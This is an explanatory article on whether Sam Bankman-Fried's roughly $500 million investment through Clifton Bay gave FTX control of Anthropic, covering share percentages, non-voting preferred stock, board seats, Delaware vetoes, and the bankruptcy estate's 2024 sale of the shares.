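# Did FTX control Anthropic? Sam Bankman-Fried's investment and the rights that came with it

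## What Bankman-Fried bought, and what a share in a company gives its owner

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it failed in November 2022, did not control the AI company Anthropic. Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 for 13.56% of the company, a stake that later fell below 8%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the technology publication Big Technology (2025) that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. When FTX went bankrupt, some people assumed that whoever took over its assets would also gain control of Anthropic, and a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, was titled *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*.

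### The companies and the people

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT, in December 2020 and started Anthropic early the next year. When the company announced Bankman-Fried's investment in April 2022, it had around 40 staff in San Francisco and had not yet released Claude. It is now among the most valuable companies in the world. Ahead of its stock-market listing in November 2026, it proposed a price range that valued it at up to roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

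Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT, traded at the quantitative firm Jane Street and in 2017 founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency for its owners' profit. He owned about 90% of Alameda, and his associate Gary Wang owned the rest. Bankman-Fried, Wang and Nishad Singh founded FTX, which opened in May 2019 as a marketplace where customers could buy and sell digital assets. Bankman-Fried was also one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and he said publicly that he was making money to give it away. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

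Bankman-Fried came to Anthropic through mutual acquaintances, who introduced him to Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. Grigera Naón, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, writes that the two moved in the same circles and shared a worry about the risks of powerful AI.

### The Series A and the Series B

A young company usually raises money in rounds, creating new shares in each one and selling them to investors. The rounds are usually named by letter. Anthropic's Series A raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese account of the investment. Both men were well-known funders in effective altruist circles. Bankman-Fried did not invest until some months later.

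The Series B was far larger, at $580 million. In its announcement, Anthropic named Bankman-Fried, "CEO of FTX", as the lead investor and listed five other participants. Tallinn invested again, alongside Jim McClave and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research. The other two were Caroline Ellison, then co-chief executive of Alameda, and Singh, the FTX co-founder. Three of the six named investors, including Bankman-Fried, therefore came from his own businesses.

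Anthropic didn't publish how much each investor paid, but if about $500 million came from Bankman-Fried, the other five supplied around $80 million. His money made up 86% of the round and, counting the Series A as well, about 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic had announced raising by then. These percentages measure his share of the money raised, which could easily be mistaken for his share of the company.

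### When the purchase happened, and who held the shares

Some accounts date the deal to 2021 and others to 2022 because they describe different events. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* and Huxiu both date Bankman-Fried's investment to October 2021. A court filing by the managers who took over FTX after its collapse, quoted in PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*, also refers to their companies' "acquisition and investment in Anthropic in 2021". The public heard about it only when the funding was announced on 29 April 2022, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) covered the same day. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a compilation of share data drawn largely from corporate filings, dates the closing of the Series B to one day earlier.

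Most likely, the lead investor committed or paid months before the company had raised the rest of the money, and the company waited for the whole round before announcing anything, as companies often do. The year 2021 is well supported because the owner's side gave it in a court filing, while the month comes from press accounts.

The shares belonged to a Delaware company called Alameda Research Ventures LLC, later renamed Clifton Bay Investments LLC. Neither Bankman-Fried nor FTX owned them, although the announcement named Bankman-Fried and newspapers usually write "FTX's stake". In Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the sale of some of the shares during the bankruptcy, the company warranted that it held full title to them and had not previously sold or converted any.

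In a sworn statement, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022), the restructuring specialist who became FTX's chief executive on the day of the bankruptcy, sorted Bankman-Fried's businesses into four groups: the American exchange, the international exchange, Alameda's trading operation, and companies that made private investments. He put Clifton Bay in the last group. Bankman-Fried directly owned about 67% of Clifton Bay, so Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* is imprecise in calling it a subsidiary of FTX.

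Clifton Bay depended on its sister companies for money. Its balance sheet for September 2022 showed $1.52 billion of assets, nearly all of them investments, and almost exactly as much debt to related companies, including $1.4 billion owed to Alameda Research Ltd. Ray cautioned that he had no confidence in balance sheets from Bankman-Fried's time, so these figures are rough at best. Prosecutors later concluded that the $500 million had come from FTX's customers.

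Ray found that Bankman-Fried controlled all four groups, so the corporate layers matter less to the question of control than they might seem to. Until November 2022, he was the person who could use whatever rights came with the Anthropic shares. "FTX's stake" is therefore a tolerable shorthand, though the exchange itself was not the shareholder.

### Value, votes and directors

The rights that come with a share vary. A share can give its owner part of any dividends, part of the proceeds if someone buys the company, and whatever another investor will pay for the share before then. It can carry votes on matters the company puts to its shareholders, such as a merger or a change to its charter. It can also carry the right to name directors, who sit on the board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions.

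In the simplest kind of company, every share carries all of these rights equally, and a person with 51% of the shares can elect the board and so control the company. But a company can also sell shares with no vote, or promise a board seat by contract to an investor with too few votes to win one. Such a seat gives the investor a voice and a good deal of information, but only one vote in five on a board of five. Control, in the sense that matters here, requires a majority of the votes or the board seats.

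Anthropic's later share structure separates these rights unusually sharply. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list on the Nasdaq, describes several classes of common stock, and four of them are enough to show the separation.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on value | Votes on general matters | Say over the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Buyers in the public offering, among others | Yes | One per share | Votes on the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose |
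| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company | None | None | Elects a majority of the directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total | Votes on the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose |

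A percentage of ownership alone doesn't determine who runs a company. Under the share classes in Anthropic's 2026 listing, an investor could own a third of the company's value in Class N shares and have no ordinary vote. The trust that picks most of the board owns none of the value. These are not the terms on which Bankman-Fried bought in 2021.

Clifton Bay held 44,539,240 Series B preferred shares, according to the bankruptcy filings that Huxiu cites. Preferred shares carry contractual rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. The standard one is the right to be paid before common shareholders when the company is sold.

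Suppose a buyer had paid $1 billion for Anthropic just after the Series B, and Anthropic's investors had the most common terms, which let each investor either take back what it paid or convert to common shares and take its percentage of the price. The investors would have taken back their $704 million, including $500 million for Bankman-Fried's company, and the founders and staff would have divided the remaining $296 million. His company's 13.56% of the price would have been only $136 million. At a sale price of $10 billion, that percentage would be worth about $1.36 billion, so his company would convert its shares instead of taking back $500 million. This preference protects an investor's money. Voting rights are separate, and companies can issue preferred shares with or without them.

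### From 86% of the round to 13.56% of the company

The 86% and the 13.56% are the same $500 million as a share of different totals. The 86% is its share of the new money raised in the Series B, and the 13.56% is its share of the whole company, including everything the founders, staff and Series A investors already owned.

If $500 million buys 13.56%, then the price implied for the whole company is

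$500 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ $3.7 billion.

That is close to the $4 billion valuation that someone replying in the *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* thread took from a press report. The share data are also consistent, since Notice.co lists the Series B price as $11.2261 a share, and 44,539,240 shares at that price cost $500.0 million.

At the same valuation, the entire $580 million round bought about 15.7% of Anthropic, leaving about 84% with the people who already held shares. Even if Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Singh and every other Series B investor had acted together, and all their shares had carried full votes, this purchase would have given them less than a sixth of the company.

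The Series A investors paid $2.5656 a share and received about 48.6 million shares for their $124 million. A few months later, Bankman-Fried spent four times as much but got fewer shares, because the price had more than quadrupled. An investor can therefore supply more of a company's cash than anyone else without being its largest owner.

His percentage then shrank through dilution, without Clifton Bay selling anything. When a company issues new shares to other people, each existing holder has the same number of shares out of a larger total. The 44.5 million shares were 13.56% of about 328 million. By January 2024 they were 7.84%, which implies a total of about 568 million. Most of that increase came from the Series C of 2023 and the Series D, which closed in January 2024. The share classes that Notice.co lists for those two rounds add up to as many as 225 million new shares, and grants to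 employees could plausibly account for the rest.

Dilution reduces a shareholder's percentage of the company, and with it any voting weight, but the shares can still rise in value. Most of the Series D shares were priced at about $30. At that price, Clifton Bay's shares, which it had bought for $500 million, were worth about $1.34 billion.

Press reports often pair the 2021 price of FTX's stake with its 2024 percentage. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives the stake as around 8% and adds that FTX "purchased the stake for $500 million in 2021". Coinspeaker says Bankman-Fried invested $500 million "to acquire an 8% stake". In fact, the $500 million bought 13.56%, which had been diluted to 7.84% by early 2024 and is rounded up to 8% in these reports. If it had bought only 8%, Anthropic would have been worth $6.25 billion in 2021, about 70% more than the price he actually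 paid implies. The mistake understates what Bankman-Fried bought, so it cannot be the source of the idea that FTX controlled Anthropic.

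## Whether the shares gave FTX any control

Bankman-Fried's shares almost certainly gave him no vote on ordinary company business and no seat on Anthropic's board. Delaware law probably gave their holder one narrow veto, over changes to the terms of the shares. Informal influence is harder to rule out because it leaves few records, but nobody has published an example of it.

### Votes

Amodei gave the fullest account in July 2025, when he told Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected rapid progress in AI and cared about safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei doesn't explain the red flags in Kantrowitz's article, but he says Bankman-Fried's behaviour proved "much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

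By then Bankman-Fried was in prison, and Amodei had an obvious reason to say he had been careful. But more than a year earlier, in May 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had also told TIME that holders of the Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, had no voting rights. One of the company's early investors has described the shares the same way. Other people could check Israel's claim, because Fidelity and an Abu Dhabi state fund had just agreed to buy some of these shares under a contract in which they accepted all the company documents governing the shares.

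In March 2024, the press reported that the shares for sale had no votes. These reports rest on one CNBC story based on unnamed people, which Newsio (2024) reprinted and Ligon summarised in *Bankers Are Lining Up Buyers for FTX's 8% Stake*. Both versions call the holding "class B" shares, but Clifton Bay Investments defined them in the sale contract as "Series B Preferred Stock". The B in "Series B" refers to the funding round, while a class letter more often distinguishes kinds of common stock. The error could mislead readers who know Meta or Alphabet, where Class B shares carry ten votes each.

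Anthropic seems not to have said publicly in 2022 or 2023 whether FTX's shares carried voting rights. When FTX failed, outsiders could only guess. One person replying in the *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* thread suggested that the shares might be entirely non-voting, but thought the company's governing documents were not public.

One of those documents, the certificate of incorporation, is public. It sets the rights of each kind of share, and a Delaware company files it with the state, where anyone can order a copy. In June 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's current certificate and its past versions, and he quoted parts of the current one in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch. The current certificate has a category called "Non-Voting Preferred Stock", which does not count in general shareholder votes, so it provides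 for the kind of share that Amodei and Israel described.

The quoted passages don't identify the series in that category. The letter of a series isn't enough to show whether a share has voting rights, since Stein-Perlman noted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that some Series C shares have them and others do not. The certificate in force in April 2022 would be the best evidence of the Series B voting terms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that Stein-Perlman had shared the certificates from 2021 to 2024 in an online folder, but neither man quoted those terms in his post.

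Israel and CNBC's sources were describing the shares as they stood in 2024, but the shares probably had no votes in 2022 either. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, a company needs the consent of a series of shares to remove a right from that series alone. Clifton Bay held about 86% of the Series B, so after November 2022 the managers of the FTX estate would have had to agree to give up the votes. They had a duty to protect the value of the shares for creditors, and there is no sign that they agreed to this.

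Bankman-Fried's company probably held no shares for the first months of its investment. The sale contract lists an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round. The standard version gives the investor no shareholder vote until then. The parties amended the M-SAFE's purchase agreement on 27 April 2022, a day before the Series B closed, so it most likely turned into shares at the closing, about six and a half months before FTX went bankrupt.

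### If the shares had carried votes

Even with one vote per share, the other shareholders could have outvoted a 13.56% holder by more than six to one.

Delaware law recognises control below 50% for some purposes. Section 203, a statute meant to slow hostile takeovers, restricts deals between a company and anyone who acquires 15% of its voting stock without the board's approval. It also presumes that a holder of 20% has control, unless the evidence shows otherwise. The statute mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares, so it would not normally have applied to Anthropic in 2022. It is still a useful comparison, and FTX's 13.56% stake falls below both thresholds. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules treats a minority shareholder as a controller only if it has at least a third of the votes and real managerial power.

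These tests measure a person's share of the votes, which can exceed their share of the company if other shares don't vote. Anthropic had about 328 million shares after the Series B. Clifton Bay's 44.5 million would have made up 20% of the votes only if about 106 million of the other 284 million were non-voting, and half the votes only if about 239 million of them (84%) were.

The first case is conceivable. Share totals for young companies often include options that employees have not exercised, which carry no votes, so FTX's voting percentage might have been a few points above 13.56%. The second case would have required the founders to keep almost no votes in their own company.

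### The board

Lead investors often ask for a contractual right to a board seat. Amodei's account is the only direct evidence on whether Bankman-Fried got one, but the sale contract is consistent with it. The contract lists seven documents that governed Clifton Bay's rights as an investor in Anthropic. Two concern the SAFE, two are the company's charter and bylaws, and the other three are standard venture agreements on investors' rights, share sales and voting. The list includes no separate letter giving Bankman-Fried a seat.

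This is modest support, because the contract's definition also covers any side letters that the list leaves out, and companies usually record board seats in the voting agreement, whose terms Anthropic has not published. The listed voting agreement also dates from January 2024, long after Bankman-Fried lost his companies.

FTX was subject to a voting agreement even though it had no votes. These agreements commonly also oblige investors to go along with a sale of the company once the required majority approves it, so a company has reason to include its non-voting investors.

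Under the certificate that Stein-Perlman read, the board had five seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was to choose three directors, holders of the voting common stock were to elect one, and a group called the "Electing Preferred Holders" was to elect one. He could not tell who belonged to that group. Even if Clifton Bay had been in it, the whole group elected only one of the five directors.

### Vetoes

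Investors in young companies often bargain for vetoes, usually over a sale or closure of the company, charter changes that hurt them, and the issue of new shares that rank ahead of theirs. A veto doesn't let an investor run the company, but an investor who can block the next funding round can demand a good deal in return for consent.

New funding rounds normally need shareholders' consent. The NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the American venture capital trade association, assumes that a board can't create a new series of preferred stock without first asking shareholders to amend the charter. Anthropic raised money often, so a veto over new rounds would have been valuable.

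Its strength would have depended on whose consent the company needed. The percentages below are for April 2022, on the assumption that all Series B investors paid the same price.

| Group whose majority must consent | Clifton Bay's part of the group | Could it block a decision alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shareholders, with one vote per share | 13.56% | No |
| All preferred shareholders (Series A and B together) | About 44% | No, but it would need few allies |
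| Series B shareholders only | About 86% | Yes |

A separate veto for the Series B would therefore have given Bankman-Fried a personal veto, as long as he controlled Clifton Bay. It is unknown whether Anthropic granted one. The terms would be in the 2022 certificate or in the investors' rights agreement, which is private.

Under the later certificate, one way to change the rules of the Long-Term Benefit Trust until November 2025 was to win three separate majorities: of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A, and of all the other voting preferred stock. Series A investors therefore had a separate vote that Series B investors lacked, and non-voting preferred stock did not count. On this subject at least, Anthropic was evidently willing to give its first investors protections that it did not give investors in the much larger round that followed.

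The shares carried one veto regardless of the contracts' terms. Section 242 gives shareholders a class vote on charter amendments that would make their own shares worse, even if those shares otherwise have no votes. For example, Anthropic would have needed a majority of the Series B shares, and therefore Bankman-Fried's consent, to halve the amount that Series B investors would get back first in a sale of the company. Delaware courts read this protection narrowly, and a company can generally issue new shares that rank ahead of the old ones without triggering it. Bankman-Fried could have used the veto to defend the value of his investment, but it gave him no say over which models Anthropic trained or when it released them.

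Anthropic had some power over him as a shareholder. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's founders could reject buyers for the FTX stake. The sale contract also refers to the company's consent to the transfer. In a notice on share scams, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval is void. The FTX estate had to ask for consent to sell, which a shareholder who controlled the board could have obtained easily.

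### Influence without votes

Formal rights arguably matter less than money. Bankman-Fried had supplied about 71% of the money Anthropic had announced raising, and the company would need billions more to train large models. Founders who expect to ask an investor for more money have good reason to keep him happy, whether or not he can vote. Delaware judges accept a version of this argument, and have treated some minority shareholders as controllers because they dominated a company's decisions in practice. Bankman-Fried also had social ties to Anthropic through effective altruism, a movement Kantrowitz describes as close to the company in those years.

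People have since raised the same worry about Amazon and Google. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's board might one day have to partner with a big technology company to get capital, or else "swallow any other kind of potential poison pill". Israel's answer, that neither company holds voting shares, doesn't address the pressure that a need for capital could put on the board, and neither does the same answer about FTX.

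An investor's leverage comes mostly from money he has not yet handed over, so Bankman-Fried had the most leverage before he signed the SAFE in October 2021. If Amodei's account is right, Bankman-Fried invested $500 million and got neither votes nor a board seat, which is less than a lead investor usually gets. That would be strange if he had been dictating terms. Perhaps he didn't care about the terms, but that would mean he was not seeking control.

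Once Anthropic had the money, Bankman-Fried could not take it back, and his influence depended on the hope that he would invest again. He lost that influence when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Amazon and Google have more influence because they also sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on. They supplied most of the money Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024, which TIME put at $7 billion.

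No one has published a case in which Bankman-Fried changed a decision at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that he had no influence, because conversations between founders and investors rarely become public. Most likely Amodei listened to him as founders listen to any large investor, but did not have to do what he asked.

### Who held the power

The founders probably controlled Anthropic in 2022. The Series A and Series B investors together owned about 30% of the company, which left about 70% for the founders and staff. Anthropic has not published how the votes were divided then.

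The Long-Term Benefit Trust came later. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust's special stock, Class T, when it closed its Series C in 2023. The trust would at first choose one of the five directors and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). TIME reported that the second seat was due in July 2024 and the third that November.

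The founders' special share is newer still. Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that it would issue this single Class F share, which carries a narrow majority of the general votes, to the seven co-founders' company just before the stock-market listing. New stock cannot dilute it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share lapses once the number of co-founders in that company has stayed below three for 90 days.

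On paper, the trust picks most of the board and the founders win most other votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company. He thinks they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust takes over only after enough founders have left.

The non-voting Class N stock, whose holders include Amazon and Google, is the 2026 class closest to what Amodei says he gave Bankman-Fried. They differ in at least one way. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, whereas CNBC's sources described the FTX shares as non-voting while the estate was offering them to new investors.

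## What the bankruptcy estate could do with the shares

FTX and its sister companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 and 14 November 2022. The managers who replaced Bankman-Fried could keep or sell the Anthropic shares, but they could not use them to run Anthropic, because a bankruptcy estate takes over the debtor's property with only the rights the debtor had.

The rule comes from section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which puts the debtor's property into the estate as it stood on the day of the filing. State law and the debtor's contracts determine what that property includes, so shares that had no vote before the filing still had none afterward. The Code also generally prevents a company from enforcing a clause that takes property away from a shareholder for going bankrupt, so Anthropic could not simply have cancelled the shares.

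John Ray, FTX's new chief executive, now made the decisions for Clifton Bay. He inherited the narrow veto over changes to the terms of the Series B shares. If Clifton Bay had held a contractual right to name a director, he would probably have inherited that too.

While the estate was a shareholder, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and replaced its bylaws, its certificate of incorporation and its main agreements with investors. No published record shows Ray's team directing any of this. They had little reason to object, because the value of the shares was rising.

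### Whether the estate could take back the $500 million

A bankruptcy estate can sue to reverse, or "claw back", some payments that the debtor made before it failed, a power the debtor itself lacked. In late 2022, some people worried that the estate would do this to Anthropic. Anthropic had presumably spent some of the $500 million already, so a successful suit would have made the estate a large creditor. Creditors have no votes, but the estate could have used such a large claim to bargain hard with a young company.

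Section 548 of the Code covers payments made within two years before the filing, so a payment in October 2021 was recent enough. It offers two grounds for a suit:

- **The debtor got too little in return.** The estate must show that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or close to it. This would have been hard to prove, because Clifton Bay received shares at the Series B price.
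- **The debtor meant to cheat its creditors.** The evidence that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits would have helped here. But a recipient that acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that it gave value for it, and Anthropic had given shares.

A recipient can lose the good-faith defence if it ignored signs of fraud. Amodei's remark about red flags might have interested the estate's lawyers, but he made it in July 2025, after the usual deadline for such suits had passed. He also didn't say the red flags had anything to do with stolen money.

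The estate also had a commercial reason not to sue. To get the $500 million back, it would probably have had to give up the shares or their value, which would have lost it money once the shares were worth more than $500 million. In 2023 the estate did sue over an investment that had lost its value, seeking to recover more than $240 million that FTX had spent buying Embed, a stock-trading business for which the best new offer was $1 million.

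The estate almost certainly never sued Anthropic. In early 2024 the American Bankruptcy Institute reported on the estate's major lawsuits, which named former associates of Bankman-Fried and crypto firms such as Bybit that had withdrawn money before the bankruptcy. No report of a suit against Anthropic has surfaced. The deadline for suing was November 2024, unless the two sides had agreed to extend it, and by then the estate had sold all its Anthropic shares at a large profit.

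### The halted sale and the criminal trial

The estate first tried to sell the shares in June 2023 but paused after bidders had spent months examining the investment, according to Cryptonewz (2024). The delay turned out well for creditors. At the $4 billion valuation the press reported in March 2023, even an undiluted 13.56% stake would have been worth about $540 million. By that autumn, Anthropic was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion.

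The higher figure came up at Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, where his lawyers wanted to tell the jury about the investment. *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) reported that prosecutors asked the judge on 8 October 2023 to stop them. The prosecutors wrote that the indictment accused him of misappropriating customer deposits to make investments, and that it was "immaterial" whether some of those investments later made money. They also called the rise in Anthropic's value speculative, noting that investors had once valued FTX in the billions too and that its shares were now worth nothing.

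Blockworks' *Could FTX’s Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* quotes the central argument that investing stolen money in the hope of repaying it is no defence. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried the following month. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared the argument that customers would be repaid to that of a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence.

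### The customers' claim to the shares

In early February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a single approval to sell all or some of the shares "at different times, and by different means", according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. The estate's lawyers argued that the market for AI companies was volatile, and that seeking approval for each sale separately could make it miss a good price.

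A group of FTX customers objected. According to BTW Media's *FTX authorised to liquidate assets selling Anthropic shares*, they argued that FTX did not really own the shares because it had bought them with money embezzled from customers' deposits.

The argument has a basis in law. When someone buys property with stolen money, a court can treat the buyer as holding that property in trust for the victims. If the buyer then goes bankrupt, the victims can claim the property itself, ahead of ordinary creditors. But they have to trace their money into the property, which would have been difficult here because FTX and Alameda had mixed customers' money with their own, and Clifton Bay had borrowed heavily from Alameda.

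The customers had a strong financial reason to try. PYMNTS noted that the estate planned to repay them at November 2022 cryptocurrency prices. That meant about $16,900 for a bitcoin that was trading above $50,000 by the hearing. Ordinary creditors would receive a fixed dollar amount, while the owners of the Anthropic shares would also receive the gain in the shares' value.

The two sides compromised in court on 22 February. David Adler, the lawyer who had objected, won wording in the order that preserved the customers' rights, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The estate could sell the shares, and the customers could argue later that the proceeds belonged to them. "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything," Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, told the court. The estate already had $6.4 billion in cash,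 as Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) reported, so it could pay any group of customers that later won its case.

Judge John Dorsey approved the sale that day and issued the written order a week later. The dispute was about who would get the money. Even if the customers had won the shares outright, the same limits on voting would have applied.

### The buyers

On 22 March 2024 Clifton Bay agreed to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers at $30.0045 a share, or $884 million in total. The percentages below assume that Anthropic had about 568 million shares.

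| Buyer | Shares | Price | Part of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATIC Third International, linked to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala | 16,664,167 | $500 million | 2.9% |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100 million | 0.6% |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45 million | 0.3% |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30 million | 0.2% |
| The other 20 buyers | 6,969,266 | $209 million | 1.2% |

Mubadala's company paid as much for 37% of the holding as Bankman-Fried had paid for all of it. The smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation, which spent about $5 million, and an individual, Craig Falls, who spent about $20 million. The estate divided the shares among so many buyers that nobody took over its whole stake of nearly 8%.

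The Clifton Bay Investments contract let the estate keep looking for better offers until the court approved these sales. If a new buyer offered a higher price, the estate could cut the allocations of the existing buyers, who could raise their own bids to keep their shares. Blockworks reported that the deadline for objecting to the sales was 1 April.

The estate sold the remaining 15.1 million shares later in 2024, bringing its total proceeds to about $1.34 billion, about $840 million more than Bankman-Fried had paid. That total implies a price of about $30 a share for the second batch as well.

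All the buyers together spent $1.34 billion, but Grigera Naón attributes that whole sum to Jane Street. Even if Jane Street had also bought every share in the second batch, it would have spent only about $550 million. She also calls the 2024 prices "firesale" prices, although most investors in Anthropic's Series D had just paid about $30 a share too.

### Anthropic's say over who could buy

Unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors as buyers for the FTX shares and that its executives cited national security, according to a March 2024 summary by The Block. Anthropic did not object to all Gulf state money, since the sources also described Mubadala as an interested buyer, and a Mubadala company later made the largest purchase.

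The sale contract suggests that Anthropic could turn buyers away. To complete a purchase, each buyer needed transfer documents that included Anthropic's consent and an agreement signed by the buyer, Clifton Bay and Anthropic. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's claims on the property, but this contract made an exception for the transfer restrictions in Anthropic's documents. Those restrictions applied to the estate and then to its buyers.

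It is less clear which document gave Anthropic this power. The contract lists a right of first refusal agreement from January 2024. Under such an agreement, a shareholder who finds a buyer must first offer the shares to the company, and sometimes to other investors, on the same terms. Anthropic could have used a right like this to keep the shares from a Saudi fund, but only if it found the money to buy them. These agreements also usually restrict founders more than outside investors.

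A bylaw requiring the board's approval for any transfer would explain the exclusion better. Anthropic described such a rule in its public 2026 warning about share scams, but that doesn't prove the same rule bound Clifton Bay in 2024. The bylaws listed in the contract took effect in March 2023, after Clifton Bay had received its shares. Under Delaware law, a new restriction on transfers binds existing shares only if their holder agrees to it or votes for it.

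Anthropic's attitude to particular buyers could also change. In the March 2024 sale, investment vehicles connected with the trading platforms Forge and Hiive agreed to buy about $45 million of the FTX shares. Anthropic's 2026 warning named both firms among eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

The estate may also have wanted Anthropic's cooperation for practical reasons. It had told the court it planned to work with the company on the sale, and an open dispute could have deterred buyers.

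### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading on the Nasdaq. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated article, values FTX's former holding at $43.28 billion at that price. But the 44,539,240 shares would be worth $4.33 billion at $97.17 each, a tenth as much.

The difference comes from a stock split. Anthropic exchanged each Class A and Class N share for ten new ones on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Each new share represents a tenth of an old one, so a split does not change a holder's stake. Preferred shares normally convert into proportionally more common shares after a split, so the FTX holding would have become about 445 million shares. Adjusted for the split, Bankman-Fried paid about $1.12 a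 share and the estate sold at about $3.00. The first-day price was about 32 times what the estate received per share.

Some estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the 7.84% stake from 2024 by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion, and acknowledged that this ignored later dilution. Accounting for dilution gives a much lower figure. A value of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, the top of the proposed price range, implies about 18 billion shares, so 445 million shares would be about 2.5% of the company. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $37 billion.

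Bankman-Fried has criticised the managers for selling, in an interview with the *New York Times* that Grigera Naón cites. The court had let them sell in stages, so they could have kept some of the shares. But customers had been waiting for their money since 2022, and keeping the shares would have meant betting money owed to them on a single young company. Much of the later gain went to the buyers who kept their shares. At the first-day closing price, the shares that Jane Street agreed to buy for $100 million in March 2024 would be worth about $3.2 billion, and those that Mubadala's company agreed to buy for $500 million would be worth about $16.2 billion.

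## Where the claim of control appeared, and how it was answered

Very few people have claimed outright that FTX controlled Anthropic. The clearest case is a question from a user named Ofer on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 November 2022, the day after the last FTX companies filed for bankruptcy. Ofer dropped the idea after reading the first replies. Since then, critics have mostly talked about where Anthropic's money came from and what it has in common with Bankman-Fried.

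### The forum question of November 2022

The thread now titled *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* was originally titled "If FTX/Alameda currently control Anthropic, who will end up controlling it?" Ofer cited a Bloomberg column that had picked out a $500 million entry for Anthropic on the rough balance sheet FTX showed to possible rescuers just before it failed. Ofer also cited Anthropic's website, which listed its two funding rounds, $580 million and $124 million, and named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor in the larger one. Ofer asked whether FTX and Alameda were likely to have more than half of the votes and, if so, who would get them next.

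The worry was reasonable on those facts, because $500 million is most of $704 million, but neither source gave the value of the whole company.

About an hour later, Ben Kuhn replied that a majority stake was "extremely unlikely". He wrote that Anthropic hadn't disclosed its valuation, but that companies very rarely sell more than half of their equity in a single funding round.

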